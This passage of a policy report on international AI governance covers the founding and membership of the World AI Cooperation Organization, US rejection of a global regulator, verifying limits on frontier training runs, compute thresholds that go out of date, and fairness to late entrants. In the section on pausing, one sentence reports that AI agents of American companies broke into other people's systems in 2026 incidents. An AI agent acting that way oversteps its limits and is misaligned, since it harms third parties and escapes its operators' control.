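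The promise about training runs would need a body to write the tests and an inspectorate to check the computing. The body writing the tests could build on the work of existing institutes and standards organisations. An inspectorate set up today would have to rely mostly on records and site visits, so it would be better at catching careless companies than determined states. A new laboratory could speed up the research but would not be necessary.

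### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The newest institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), fits none of these designs. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters. The agreement tasks it with promoting cooperation and global governance and guiding AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry's account mentions no inspections or penalties. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can create working groups, so members could later give the organisation technical tasks.

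The first signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more countries, among them Iran, Viet Nam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members. China had just become the first to approve the agreement and was still preparing for full operations, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

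No major Western democracy has joined WAICO (aicentral, *China Plants The Flag*). India also stayed out (Outlook Business, *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*). It had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for secure supplies of chips and minerals, in February (Financial Express, *What is WAICO?*). But the camps overlap. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the International Network, and Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe convention.

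China presents the organisation as an answer to countries that feel left out. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi called it a response to the Global South, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said a "handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern the technology. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists openness, controllability, mutual learning among civilisations and solidarity as its principles for AI governance. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. This is useful but small, averaging 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world.

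Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing wants to set the rules for AI as part of its plan to lead in the technology. A June 2026 study that aicentral cites compared WAICO with 15 other AI governance bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its work. China is offering a focus on development that many governments want, and it also gains influence by doing so.

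When countries agree to limit frontier training, which countries take part matters more than the motive for the agreement. An agreement between the United States and China would have covered 88% of the notable AI models of 2025. WAICO includes only one of the two, so it could train officials and agree on shared terms but could not by itself stop a race at the frontier.

### Washington's refusal

The US government rejects a global AI regulator. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that progress depends on the freedom and independence of nations rather than on bureaucratic management. This view has a democratic case as well as a commercial one, since American voters can replace a government whose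 AI policy they dislike but cannot vote out an international agency.

The US government objects to giving an outside body authority over American companies, but not to control as such. On 12 June 2026, according to Financial Express, it applied export controls to Anthropic's newest Claude models. It has also agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents.

The common baselines and verification methods that Guterres called for in Geneva need not go that far. Each government could enforce a baseline through its own law, with its own inspectors, and use the common methods to convince others that it was doing so. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want to go further, to a system centred on the United Nations, because they think national rules cannot effectively restrain a technology that crosses borders so easily. Gill warned that if national rules differ, developers may move to wherever oversight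 is weakest. A baseline negotiated directly between the United States and China would be more likely to win support in Washington than a UN agency, but other countries would have little say in it.

### Advantage, cheating and the power to write rules

A country that leads in AI gives up more by pausing than a country that is behind. A pause that binds everyone would preserve some of the lead, as supporters of joint limits argue, but the country behind can still use the time to copy published ideas, improve its chips and train more efficiently below the limit. The leader therefore needs another reason to agree, such as fear of what its own untested models might do. The incidents of 2026 strengthened that reason for American companies because their agents broke into other people's systems.

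If a country can hide a training run until it is finished, the countries that kept their promise are worse off than they would be with no agreement. But detection doesn't have to be perfect. If inspectors have a 50% chance each month of finding a secret 96-day run, it has about an 11% chance of finishing unnoticed. If their monthly chance is 20%, that rises to about 49%. Frequent checks can therefore make up for imperfect ones, but only if other governments respond before the run ends. A treaty that allowed six months for consultations after an alarm would give the country time to finish the run.

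A fixed limit on computing can become outdated as AI development becomes more efficient. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, if the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a developer could match a model at the limit with an eighth of the computing after two years. Governments can plan for this by making limits easier to update. The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's computing threshold without a new law. Under the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds all parties. States that distrust one another may refuse to let a majority bind them on AI, but an expiry date would at least force them to review the limit.

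**Limits could favor incumbents.** Large companies can pay for tests and lawyers more easily than new ones, and the companies now calling for pacing are ahead. A high threshold would address much of this concern. At $2 an hour for each chip, the run in the example would cost about $140 million in computing alone, so the rule would not apply to a start-up or university that stayed well below the threshold. But falling costs would bring more developers under the rule, and so would lowering the threshold to keep up with better methods.

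The same objection is harder to answer for countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and asks all others not to acquire nuclear weapons. A limit that let the first few countries keep models above the threshold while demanding years of paperwork from the next would look much the same to Brazil or Indonesia. The nuclear treaty offers help with peaceful uses in return, and an AI agreement would probably have to offer access to tested models and computing power. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, who co-chaired the Geneva session on safe AI, said that a safety standard set by a few is neither accountable nor safe. Countries without a frontier developer would want a vote on the tests as well as a share of the benefits.
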